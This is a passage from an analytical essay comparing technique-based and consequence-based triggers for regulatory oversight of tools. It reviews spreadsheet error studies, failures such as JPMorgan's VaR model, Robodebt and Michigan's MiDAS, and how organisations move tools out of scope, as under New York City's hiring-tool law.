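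Consequence triggers are open to the same pressures, as Colorado's rewritten law shows. A regulator that wants to reduce the burden on banks can raise a materiality threshold as easily as it can add the word "complex" to a definition. But raising the threshold exempts the tools with the least at stake first, while adding "complex" exempts simple tools no matter how much depends on them.

Narrowing a definition can also correct a mistake. If the 2011 wording made banks spend time on harmless spreadsheets, excluding spreadsheets would let validators concentrate on the scorecard and the decision trees. Whether that was an improvement depends on how often spreadsheets contain serious errors, and the agencies gave no figures on this when they made the change.

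## Are simple tools reliable? Studies of spreadsheet errors

Since the 1980s, researchers have measured how often spreadsheets contain errors, by auditing those that organisations use and by watching people build new ones. Their results bear on whether a technique trigger can safely exempt such tools.

### Audits and experiments

The best-known figures come from Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko 2016) lists six studies in which inspectors examined 85 spreadsheets, typically for several days each, and found errors in 94%. Commercial auditing firms did most of this work. Companies probably pay for an audit mainly when a spreadsheet is large or important, so the figure may not hold for small everyday ones.

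Panko also summarises 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people, working alone, built spreadsheets for various tasks. On average, 3.9% of the cells were wrong. Professional programmers do only slightly better before testing, with errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines of code across four large sets of industry records. Panko concludes that the errors come from people rather than from spreadsheet programs. If so, a simpler technique won't prevent mistakes as long as a person has to write the formulas.

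Practice may not reduce spreadsheet errors much. *Teaching spreadsheet development using peer audit and self-audit methods for reducing error* (2008) cites a study that found no significant difference in error rates among undergraduates, business students with little spreadsheet experience, and business students with at least 250 hours of experience.

One of these exercises, the Wall Task, is about as small as the bank's loan spreadsheet. Participants prepare a bid to build a wall in either lava rock or brick, given its dimensions, wages, material prices and a profit margin. *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili, 2026) includes a correct solution with eight formulas. Yet 38% of participants with a background in information systems made errors, according to *Development and Experimentation of a Software Tool for Identifying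 High Risk Spreadsheets* (2016). In one study that used the task, more than half of the errors were omissions, nearly all because someone forgot to multiply by the crew size, the number of days or the hours in a day.

*Kale* (2026), a more recent experiment testing a redesigned spreadsheet system, gave participants tasks that involved five known risks. Among those using a conventional program, between 30% and 83% made the expected error for four of the risks, and nobody did for the fifth. These rates are shares of people who got a deliberately risky operation wrong, so they can't be compared directly with Panko's 1% to 5%, which are shares of cells. *Kale* nonetheless describes its rates as orders of magnitude higher.

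### Where the 94% figure comes from

In August 2024 a press release titled *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors* (2024) presented the figure as the finding of a new review. The review, *Spreadsheet quality assurance* (Poon, Lau and colleagues, 2023), analysed 122 journal and conference papers on spreadsheet quality and didn't audit any spreadsheets. One sentence in its introduction gives the 94% figure, citing two older articles, one of them by Panko. That sentence refers to "faults" and doesn't call them critical.

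*Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) traces the same percentage to a 2005 compilation by Panko, which covered 88 spreadsheets from studies published between 1995 and 2004.

The measured error rate also depends on how thoroughly the auditors looked. Panko's earlier table, in *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), combines seven field audits of 367 spreadsheets and gives an overall error rate of only 24%. The most recent audits in that table found errors in at least 86% of spreadsheets, and Panko attributes the difference to better methods. That is plausible, though the later auditors may also have received more complicated spreadsheets.

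*Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that Panko asked two professional spreadsheet auditors how many spreadsheets have serious errors. Both independently gave data suggesting that about 5% have what one of them called "show stopper" errors. But the accounting firm KPMG found errors in 91% of the 22 spreadsheets it audited, counting only errors that would matter to a decision-maker. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and must come largely from differences in which spreadsheets the auditors saw and what they regarded as serious.

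### How small error rates add up

A spreadsheet with many formulas can be very likely to contain an error even if each formula has only a few percent chance of being wrong. Suppose each formula is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. Each is then right with probability 1 − e, and all n are right with probability (1 − e)^n, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − e)^n.

| Chance that a formula is wrong | 4 formulas | 25 formulas | 100 formulas | 200 formulas |
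|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 1% | 4% | 22% | 63% | 87% |
| 3.9% | 15% | 63% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The bank's loan spreadsheet might need four formulas. At the average error rate in Panko's laboratory studies, 3.9% per formula, it would have about a one in seven chance of containing an error. For the Wall Task, which needs eight formulas, the same calculation gives a 27% chance, fairly close to the 38% of participants who made an error.

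The top row of the table is close to the error rate for finished commercial software. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) puts that rate at 0.1% to 0.2% of lines of code, after companies have devoted 30% to 40% of their development effort to testing and inspection.

Real formulas aren't independent, mainly because people copy them. If someone writes a wrong formula for January and drags it across to December, it is usually wrong twelve times. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* cites an audit of 50 spreadsheets in which a single mistake affected about ten cells on average. The number of different formulas is therefore a better value for n than the number of cells. Hermans and Murphy-Hill (2014), in *Enron's Spreadsheets and Related Emails*, found that spreadsheets with formulas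 at the energy company Enron contained an average of 2,223 formulas, but only 100 different ones. With e at 1%, an error is practically certain if n is 2,223, but has a 63% chance if n is 100.

Independence also fails because some authors are more careful than others. Suppose that half of all authors never make a mistake and the other half get 2% of their formulas wrong. The average is still 1%, but only 43% of spreadsheets with 100 different formulas would contain an error, instead of 63%. Any variation of this kind concentrates the errors in fewer spreadsheets. So the equation tends to overestimate how many spreadsheets are wrong, and it doesn't show whether an error affects a number that anybody uses.

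### How much the errors change results

*Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2007) measured how much correcting a spreadsheet's errors changed its results. The researchers recruited five volunteers at each of five organisations: two consulting companies, a financial services firm, a manufacturer and a college. Each volunteer supplied one spreadsheet. Two researchers audited it separately, using checking software, and then went through every suspicious cell with the person who had built the spreadsheet. If that person agreed a formula was wrong, the researchers corrected it and recorded the change in the most important cell it affected.

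The researchers raised 381 issues, of which 117 were errors. Correcting 47 of the errors changed no figures, often because a formula referred to the wrong cell but that cell happened to contain the right number. An error like that can start to matter as soon as someone updates one of the two cells. The other 70 errors changed a figure. Of the 66 whose effect they could calculate as a percentage, 47 changed the figure by less than 10% and four by more than 100%. The largest error in money terms was about $110 million.

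So about 80% of the errors had no effect or changed a figure by less than 10%. Even so, 16 of the 25 spreadsheets contained an error, and in 11 of them at least one error changed a figure. A change of less than 10% can also matter a lot when a decision depends on a cut-off. If the loan spreadsheet overstated everyone's spare income by 5%, most applicants would get the same answer, but the bank would approve some people just beyond the limit whom it should have refused.

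Two spreadsheets contained 66 of the 117 errors, and the five from one small consulting company had none. Powell and colleagues had the impression that a spreadsheet's quality was unrelated to what was at stake. A nearly perfect spreadsheet scheduled staff at a medical practice, where someone would quickly have noticed a mistake. At a major financial firm, the spreadsheets that calculated tax liabilities in the billions were error-prone and very hard to understand. This is only an impression from a small sample, but it counts against the hope that organisations already take the most care over the spreadsheets that matter most.

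Powell and colleagues' sample is probably less representative than they say. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers asked them for a spreadsheet they understood well, which probably excluded some of the worst. The researchers couldn't check most of the input data, and they couldn't tell from an audit whether a spreadsheet was solving the right problem. They suspect that solving the wrong problem may be the most consequential kind of mistake.

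The same researchers had earlier audited 50 spreadsheets and found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on the definition of an error. Aurigemma and Panko think this audit missed many errors, because the auditors spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet and didn't talk to the people who built it. They cite commercial audits that typically took 25 to 75 hours for a spreadsheet of moderate size. There was little evidence to settle the disagreement, since Powell and his co-authors noted in a paper on auditing that no study had compared different auditing methods on spreadsheets in actual use.

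### Enron's spreadsheets

The Enron collection is far larger than any of these samples but provides weaker evidence about errors. Hermans and Murphy-Hill extracted 15,770 readable spreadsheets from company emails that became public during the legal investigation into Enron's collapse. Of the 9,120 that contained formulas, 2,205 (24%) displayed at least one Excel error code, such as #DIV/0! for division by zero or #REF! for a reference to a cell that no longer exists.

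That 24% isn't comparable with Panko's 94%. An error code is visible to anyone who opens the file, and it may be harmless, as when a template divides by a cell nobody has filled in yet. The dangerous mistakes produce a plausible number instead of an error code. Hermans and Murphy-Hill say they couldn't identify those because they didn't know what each formula's author had intended.

The collection is better evidence of how complicated a "simple" tool can become. About three-quarters of the spreadsheets that used any functions used only the 15 most common, which include addition, subtraction, SUM and IF. A reviewer who judged the spreadsheets by their mathematics would call nearly all of them simple. But one formula depended on a chain of 1,205 cells, and more than a fifth of the spreadsheets with formulas had chains long enough for Hermans and Murphy-Hill to mark them as hard to follow. All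 the spreadsheets date from around 2000 and come from a single company, which became notorious for fraud, so other companies' spreadsheets may differ.

### Do people notice the errors?

Panko reports that people who looked for errors in spreadsheets found about 60% of them across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. This finding is relevant to an argument that supporters of technique triggers could make, that spreadsheets contain errors but anyone can open one and see what is wrong.

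In most such experiments the researchers plant the errors themselves, and planted errors may be unlike real ones. Aurigemma and Panko avoided this problem by using 44 spreadsheets in which students had made 97 errors while projecting a company's income. Other students each inspected one spreadsheet, without knowing whether it contained errors, and together they found 54 of the 97 (56%). They caught 69% of slips in carrying out a plan, such as typing errors, but only 48% of errors that came from planning the wrong calculation. A neatly written formula for the wrong quantity doesn't look odd on the page, as a typing slip often does.

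Checking software did far worse on the same spreadsheets. Five students ran two programs over them and recorded five useful flags out of 970 opportunities to flag an error. Software did much better in the audit of 50 spreadsheets by Powell's group, where automated tools found about four-fifths of the errors that the auditors found, though the auditors may have missed the kinds of errors that software can't detect.

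Experienced users aren't necessarily better than students at finding errors. In a 2004 thesis that Aurigemma and Panko describe, 65 people with an average of nearly seven years' spreadsheet experience found 37% of the planted errors. Only 15% of the participants noticed a number stored as text, an error that most of the software tools caught.

A second reader helps, but both readers are likely to miss the same difficult errors. If two people each found 60% of errors independently, together they would miss only 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Software companies use teams of three or more who study the code beforehand and examine only about 100 lines at a sitting. According to Aurigemma and Panko, a round of such inspection usually finds 60% to 80% of the errors.

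These results weaken the claim that a spreadsheet is safe because it is readable. The bank's loan spreadsheet is much shorter than most in the experiments, and a careful reader would probably catch a mistyped cell. But if the manager had compared repayments with income before tax when he meant income after tax, a reader could follow every step and still miss the mistake.

People are also poor judges of whether their own spreadsheets need checking. In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, Panko (2008) had 80 business students build a spreadsheet projecting a company's income over two years. Thirty-five worked alone, and the rest formed 15 groups of three. Students who worked alone estimated an 18% chance, on average, that they had made an error, but 86% of them had made one. The groups estimated a 13% chance, and 27% of them had made an error. When Panko later showed one class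 the results and asked who had got the task right, well over half of those who had worked alone raised their hands.

Panko also cites a 1987 study in which nine highly experienced developers built three spreadsheets each. Of the 27 spreadsheets, 63% contained errors, or 44% if omissions are not counted as errors, yet the developers rated themselves "quite confident" on average. Panko thinks overconfidence persists because people seldom test their spreadsheets and so never learn how often they were wrong. An owner's assurance that a spreadsheet is correct is therefore weak evidence for an overseer, even if the owner is honest.

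### Spreadsheets written with AI

Nearly all of these studies examine formulas that people wrote by hand, but language models now write many formulas. Thorne and Collins (2026) review the research in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* and find little evidence that AI will end the familiar kinds of error. They expect it to reduce small slips such as mistyped formulas, but warn that a model's wrong formula may be wrong everywhere people reuse it. In terms of the equation, AI may lower e while making errors less independent.

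Grossman and colleagues gave the Wall Task to Excel AI, a ChatGPT add-on that ran on GPT-4o. In one run, it first produced correct numbers without formulas and then, after a follow-up request, a spreadsheet they would have praised a student for. In another run, the numbers were again correct, but the follow-up produced a file in which some formulas were right, some were wrong and others were missing. These few runs used a model that is now old, so they don't give an error rate for current systems. The inconsistency still matters for oversight, because one good spreadsheet from a tool doesn't establish that the next will be good.

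Newer tests measure how well AI handles existing spreadsheets. In *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), the best of eight models completed 35% of business tasks correctly, but only 12% of those that involved finding and fixing errors. Developers have since replaced that model. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested 20 newer model configurations on 70 questions that professionals had written about complete workbooks. The best, Gemini 4 Argon, met all of a question's criteria, about 11 on average, in 38.3% of attempts. The questions are hard by design, because the professionals started from work at which AI had already failed. The test doesn't measure how often AI makes mistakes on ordinary spreadsheets, or how people would do on the same questions.

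Users don't seem to make up for these weaknesses by checking more. In *TableTalk* (2025), a study of an AI assistant for building spreadsheets, participants did very little testing, and evaluators later found errors in the formulas. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) gave 16 people a new tool for following an AI agent's work step by step. They found slightly more problems per session with the tool (2.1, against 1.8 without it), but their success rate barely changed (53% against 50%).

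A spreadsheet built by a language model may contain nothing but ordinary arithmetic. A trigger based on how the finished tool works would then treat it like one that a person typed, even if nobody at the bank has read the formulas.

### Are complex models any better?

These audits show that a simple technique doesn't make a tool correct. They can't show that spreadsheets are riskier than complex models, because none of them inspected machine-learning models alongside spreadsheets. A decision-tree model also contains code that people wrote, and its training data can cause further errors that a count of faulty formulas wouldn't capture.

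The spreadsheet studies give a rough error rate for simple tools but none for complex models, so they can't show which trigger would uncover more of the serious faults. In the invented example with 1,000 tools, the technique trigger did better if serious faults were less than about 64% as common in simple tools as in complex ones. If the two auditors were right that 5% of spreadsheets have a show-stopping error, more than about 8% of complex models would need to have a fault that serious for the technique trigger to do better.

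Even a direct comparison of spreadsheets and models could mislead, because they don't get the same checks. Banks validate their models, while most of the spreadsheet developers Powell and colleagues interviewed did no real testing. Commercial software starts with about as many errors as spreadsheets do and ends with far fewer, apparently because companies test it. If spreadsheets in use had more errors than validated models, the reason might be that nobody had reviewed them. A fair study would have to compare the two before any review, or give both the same review and count the remaining errors.

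## Do simple tools cause serious harm?

Most errors that auditors find in spreadsheets have little or no effect, so error rates alone are a weak reason to oversee simple tools. Supporters of consequence triggers also point to individual disasters. Five of the best documented involve a bank's risk model, an economics paper, a list of infected people and two welfare systems. The software contributed very differently to each, though all five are often described as failures of simple software.

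### JPMorgan's risk model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. A trader in the bank's London investment office held positions so large that other traders called him the London Whale. A task force set up by the bank reported on the losses in January 2013, and a US Senate subcommittee published its own report in March.

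The tool estimated value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of trading days. In January 2012 the office was over its VaR limit. At the end of the month it switched to a new model, and its VaR estimate immediately fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to the Senate's figures. That put the office back under its limit and left room for more trades.

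The new model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied data by hand from one to the next. The task force found that a formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when the modeller had meant to divide it by their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or 9.5%. Because the sum is twice the average, the error halved every movement it affected and made the portfolio look safer. The task force could not establish how much of the fall in VaR came from this error.

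The bank's reviewers knew about the copying by hand but approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process. The office never finished doing so. The reviewers did little back-testing. They also saw no need to compare the new model's results with the old one's, because they expected a more sophisticated model to be more accurate.

The spreadsheet error hid some of the danger, but the losses came from the trades and from managers who, by the Senate's count, tolerated more than 330 breaches of risk limits in four months.

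### Reinhart and Rogoff's averages

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported in a short paper that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by 0.1% a year on average. Politicians cited the paper to argue for spending cuts.

Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, repeatedly failed to reproduce the results. He found out why only after Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their spreadsheets, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). He and two of his professors recalculated average growth as 2.2% in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013).

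The spreadsheet averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, which left out five countries. This mistake lowered the published figure by 0.3 percentage points, according to a passage quoted in AlterNet's *Meet 28 Year Old Student Who Exposed Two Harvard Professors* (2014). The Excel error therefore accounts for about an eighth of the 2.3-point gap between the two averages.

The rest came from leaving out some of the available data and from how Reinhart and Rogoff weighted the countries. They gave each country equal weight, however many years its debt had been above 90% of GDP. New Zealand's single year in that group, when its economy shrank by 7.6%, therefore counted as much as Britain's 19 years, when growth averaged 2.4%. Equal weighting can be defended, because it keeps a few countries with long spells of high debt from dominating the result, but a single bad year is weak evidence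 about the effects of debt.

Reinhart and Rogoff conceded the spreadsheet error but disputed the other two criticisms, according to CNNMoney's *Reinhart & Rogoff respond to Herndon, Ash and Pollin critique*. In *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, Rogoff (2013) described the original paper as a six-page conference note and accused the critics of ignoring his later work with Reinhart.

Nobody outside the project seems to have checked the spreadsheet before publication, because papers in that conference volume did not go through ordinary peer review. Pollin, one of the critics, quotes Paul Krugman's remark that the paper may have had more immediate influence on public debate than any earlier economics paper. Still, the harm is hard to measure, because governments had other reasons to cut spending after the financial crisis and any particular budget might have been the same without the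 paper.

### England's missing Covid-19 cases

In autumn 2020 Public Health England collected positive Covid-19 tests from laboratories and passed them to NHS Test and Trace, which contacted infected people and then the people they had recently met. Part of the process used XLS, an old Excel file format that holds at most 65,536 rows. Once a file was full, the remaining cases were not passed on.

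Staff noticed the problem on the night of 2 October. Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) reported 15,841 missing cases over eight days. The patients had received their results and advice to isolate as normal, but nobody had warned their contacts, whom officials expected to number about 48,000. Any checks the agency had run beforehand had missed the limit on file size, which a test with a large enough file would have revealed.

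Two research teams estimated the consequences and reached very different answers. *Does Contact Tracing Work?* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2020) compared 315 local districts, some of which the error had affected much more than others, apparently by chance. Infections, and later deaths, rose faster in districts with more late referrals. Fetzer and Graeber's estimates ranged from about 127,000 to 185,000 additional infections and from about 1,500 to 2,050 additional deaths. They cautioned against taking these figures at face value, because infections spread between districts and do not grow linearly.

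Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, instead used individual records to compare 15,285 of the delayed cases with 43,742 others from about the same time. Tracing typically took six days for the delayed cases and three for the others. Among people outside the household who met someone infected by a delayed case, 7.9% caught the virus, compared with 5.9% in the comparison group. But most reported contacts lived in the same household, where late advice made no such difference. The researchers also found no significant difference in hospital admissions or deaths.

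Fetzer and Graeber's lower estimate implies about eight additional infections for each late referral. That is a lot for a three-day delay, though it is possible if each extra infection started a long chain. The individual records follow only a few links of each chain and miss unreported contacts. The district comparison includes the infections these records miss, but it may also pick up regional outbreaks that were already growing. Findlater and colleagues think it may overestimate the effect for that reason, and because it counted some cases as delayed that were not. Several of the Findlater team worked for the UK Health Security Agency, the successor to the agency that made the mistake.

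*Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* (Ashcroft, McSwiggan and colleagues, 2025), a review that the same agency commissioned, rated the study of individual records as high quality. The review did not include the district comparison among its studies of contact tracing, so it does not settle the dispute. The file error certainly delayed warnings to thousands of people, but it could have caused anywhere from very few deaths to well over a thousand.

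### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used automated income matching to claim back welfare payments, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The tool compared the annual income a person's employer had reported to the tax office with the income the person had reported to the welfare agency every two weeks. If the two didn't match and the person didn't explain the difference, the system often divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's actual income for each two-week period.

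Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefit. She then loses her job and collects a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $150 a fortnight (these rates are invented). She earned nothing while she claimed, so she owes nothing. Averaging her income over the year gives $1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce her benefit by $425. Over the 13 fortnights she claimed, the system would calculate a debt of $5,525.

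The division and every step after it are correct, but the law based entitlement on what a person earned in each fortnight, and an annual average is not evidence of that. In July 2023, a Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". By the time the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, the government accepted that it had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

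Staff had used income averaging before Robodebt, but they investigated only about 20,000 discrepancies a year. Automation raised this to as many as 20,000 a week and made the people accused of owing a debt responsible for disproving it. The scheme therefore became dangerous when officials automated a bad rule that was no more complex than before.

Several people with the right expertise examined the scheme. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet the next year omitted this advice. The Commission found that officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 investigation about the legal advice. Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals also rejected debts based on averaging. The department kept using the method and did not appeal against those decisions. An appeal would have brought the question before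 a court.

### Michigan's fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which, among other functions, searched for fraudulent benefit claims. A federal appeals court summarised the claimants' account of how it worked in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), which let part of their lawsuit proceed. According to the claimants, the system looked for discrepancies between what workers and employers had reported, in some cases after spreading a worker's earnings evenly over a calendar quarter. It then sent the worker a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the worker no longer used. If the worker did not answer within ten days, the system recorded a finding of fraud.

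Fraud requires intent, and an unanswered message is poor evidence of intent. State law at the time let the agency demand repayment plus a penalty of four times that amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. It found that 85% of the 40,195 findings the system had made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 that involved staff. In total, about 44,000 findings were false. The agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015, and the state agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

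Outside contractors had helped build the system and manage the project, so it was not an informal tool that the IT department had overlooked. Even so, the scale of the false findings became clear only through appeals, lawsuits and the review that followed.

### Which trigger would have covered them

The table shows how the two kinds of trigger would have applied to each tool. The entries are judgements, since most of the definitions come from other countries or later years than the tools.

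| Tool | A test for models or AI | A test of consequences |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's VaR model | Covered: a model under the 2011 US guidance | Covered: it limited how much risk traders could take |
| Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet | Not covered: it calculated averages | Covered only if governments had to check the studies they relied on |
| England's Covid-19 file | Not covered: it stored a list and passed it on | Depends on the wording |
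| Robodebt | Not covered by the EU's definition of AI: people wrote the rule | Covered |
| MiDAS fraud findings | Probably not covered: mostly fixed rules | Covered |

The consequence trigger does better, but it needs careful wording. A law like Colorado's, which depends on a tool making or recommending decisions about people, would have missed England's file, which did neither. A test based on what would happen if the tool stopped working or lost part of its data would have covered it.

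Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet is a harder case for a consequence trigger. When they built it, they could not have known how widely politicians would cite the result, so a duty on them to check it would have required a forecast of their paper's influence. A duty to check would have made more sense for a finance ministry that wanted to base a budget on the paper, because the ministry would have known exactly what was at stake.

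The two welfare systems required no such forecast. Officials expected Robodebt to save more than A$1 billion, mostly by collecting money from people on low incomes. A rule like Canada's would have applied to both Robodebt and MiDAS because it covers rule-based systems that make administrative decisions.

### What famous failures can't show

Technique triggers cover only one of the five cases, but this is weak evidence against them. The cases were chosen because they involved simple tools, so a test for complexity was nearly certain to miss most of them. A collection of neural network failures would give the opposite result.

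Even a complete list of famous failures wouldn't show which kind of tool is riskier, because it leaves out all the tools that worked. Suppose a country has a million simple tools and 10,000 complex ones, and 20 of the simple tools and five of the complex ones cause famous disasters. Simple tools would cause four-fifths of the disasters, but a complex tool would be 25 times as likely to cause one (one in 2,000, compared with one in 50,000).

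How well known a failure becomes also depends on whether anybody can find the mistake and explain it. A journalist can explain in one sentence that a spreadsheet formula stopped five rows too early. If a neural network rejects good loan applicants because of a subtle pattern in its training data, the bank may never find out. The well-known cases therefore probably make simple tools look more harmful than they are.

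People also simplify the causes when they retell these cases. The World Economic Forum's guide attributed the −0.1% figure to "a basic Excel error", although most of the gap came from choices about data and weights. In the Covid-19 case, the estimate of more than 1,500 deaths makes a better headline than the later finding of limited harm. Anyone citing these cases in arguments about oversight should check how much of the harm the tool caused.

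Robodebt alone refutes the claim that simple tools are harmless enough to ignore. The cases don't settle the weaker claim that reviewers should look at complex tools first because those fail more often.

The cases also do not show that a review would have prevented the harm. JPMorgan's reviewers knew that the VaR model relied on spreadsheets and approved it. Australian officials had legal advice against averaging about five years before they stopped using it. A wider trigger would not have helped in either case, because the tools had already reached people who could have stopped them. JPMorgan needed more thorough reviewers, and Australia needed to prevent officials from leaving lawyers' objections out of a Cabinet paper. The case for a wider trigger is strongest for England's file, since a single test with a large file would probably have been enough to prevent the harm.

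### The case for ordinary controls

Supporters of technique triggers can reasonably reply that none of the five cases needed AI oversight. An automatic count of the cases sent and received would have caught England's missing rows. Reinhart and Rogoff's error came to light once another researcher had the file, so a rule that authors publish their data would have been enough. JPMorgan needed someone to test the formulas. Robodebt needed a binding legal opinion, and the people MiDAS declared frauds needed a fair hearing first.

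These remedies are cheaper than the reviews that regulators design for machine learning, and they fit the faults better. An AI specialist who checked Robodebt for hidden bias and unexplained results could have approved it, because the calculation gave the same answer every time and was simple enough to explain on one page. Calling such a scheme "AI" might even have done harm by sending it to data scientists when it needed a lawyer's review.

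The reply is weaker as a defence of leaving simple tools out of oversight altogether. No organisation can count every row, test every formula and ask a lawyer about every rule, so there must also be a trigger for deciding which tools get these checks. The obvious reason to check England's file or Robodebt was the number of people an error would affect. Supporters of technique triggers who want strong ordinary controls on important spreadsheets have therefore accepted a consequence trigger for those controls. They disagree with the other side mainly about whether AI regulators should run them.

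That disagreement still matters, because duties written for AI can be the wrong ones even when the trigger is right. Many regimes require a person to take part in automated decisions. In Michigan, 44% of fraud findings with staff involvement were false, compared with 85% of those without it. Staff may have handled different kinds of case, so the comparison doesn't show how much their involvement helped. Even if it explains the whole difference, nearly half of the findings were still wrong when staff took part. Requiring evidence of intent would have addressed the fault directly, whether a clerk or a computer made the finding.

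## Which trigger is easier to evade?

A rule like Canada's would have covered Robodebt, but only if officials had accepted that it applied to their tool. Most regimes let the organisation that uses or sells a tool decide whether the rules apply, and often nobody checks that decision. An organisation that wants less oversight therefore has room to move a tool out of scope. The ways to evade a technique trigger mostly differ from the ways to evade a consequence trigger.

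### Ways out of scope

The easiest way to evade a technique trigger is to relabel the system. The bank in the loan example could call its scorecard a "calculator" or an end-user computing tool (a spreadsheet or script that staff build for themselves). The scorecard would work as before, but it would move to a list with lighter checks.

The bank could also split the tool into parts. One program might estimate each applicant's spending, a second turn the estimate into points, and a third compare the points with a cut-off. The bank could then say that the program that makes the decision does only simple arithmetic. Splitting can also help the bank evade a consequence trigger, because the bank can say that the first two programs don't decide anything.

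Switching to a method that the trigger doesn't cover takes more effort. For instance, a US bank that replaces its scorecard with a language-model agent is no longer covered by the 2026 guidance on models. The switch may make the bank's lending decisions better or worse.

Changing a tool's label or method doesn't help much in evading a consequence trigger, because the bank still uses the tool to decide on loans. The bank could instead add a nominal human step, such as a loan officer who clicks "confirm" on every recommendation. A vendor could narrow the tool's stated purpose by saying that it organises applicants' documents when it actually ranks the applicants. Or the tool's owner could understate its impact by arguing that a refused applicant can try another lender.

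### When leaving scope is legitimate

Evasion means changing a tool's description while the tool, its use and its hazards stay the same. Some tools leave a trigger's scope for good reasons. In April 2026 the US banking agencies excluded simple arithmetic from their guidance on models, so a bank that then removed spreadsheets that only add up figures from its model inventory was doing what the agencies intended. A company can also change a tool to remove its hazard. If a lender replaces a tree model with a scorecard that anyone can read, a trigger aimed at opacity has achieved its purpose.

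Suppose the bank removes two spreadsheets from its inventory after April 2026. One is the manager's loan spreadsheet. The other contains the scorecard's weights, which someone has copied in as a table of points. Both spreadsheets only do arithmetic, but the weights in the second still come from a statistical method and past loans. A reviewer who opened only the spreadsheets could miss this difference, so a bank that removes a tool from its inventory should record its reason and the tool's origin.

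### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, provides the best public evidence on how organisations decide whether a trigger covers them. It requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

The law's trigger requires both tests. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the tool must derive from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" and must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does the latter if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

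An employer can satisfy the wording about weight without much reducing the tool's influence. Suppose it ranks applicants by a total score, with a weight of 30% on the tool's score and 35% each on an interview and a work sample. If interviewers and assessors give everyone between 70 and 75 out of 100, while the tool's scores run from 0 to 100, the tool's score can separate two applicants by 30 points in the total. The interview and work sample together can separate them by only 3.5. The tool then decides nearly every ranking, even though the employer can truthfully say it has the lowest weight.

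In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked how many employers had published what the law requires. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. The students and researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

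That figure is low, since surveys suggest that employers use such tools widely. The figure for employers in general may be even lower, because the researchers drew their sample partly from companies they already knew had published audits. But students could have missed hard-to-find pages, and they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

Nobody outside a company can tell whether the law applies to it, so the 5% isn't a compliance rate. An employer without an audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When Consumer Reports wrote to the employers on the researchers' behalf, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right. One company used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, which lawfully put it outside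 the law's scope.

One employer published an audit but included a long disclaimer saying that its tool wasn't covered. Some employers told candidates that they didn't rely solely on automated tools, although a tool can be covered without being the only factor.

The published audits may also be skewed towards favourable results. They report impact ratios, which divide the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the most-selected group. US regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors in a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that threshold, and some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

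Employers have a reason to withhold bad results or to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but a rejected applicant could use a low one in a federal discrimination case. The city can fine an employer at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but a federal case could cost much more.

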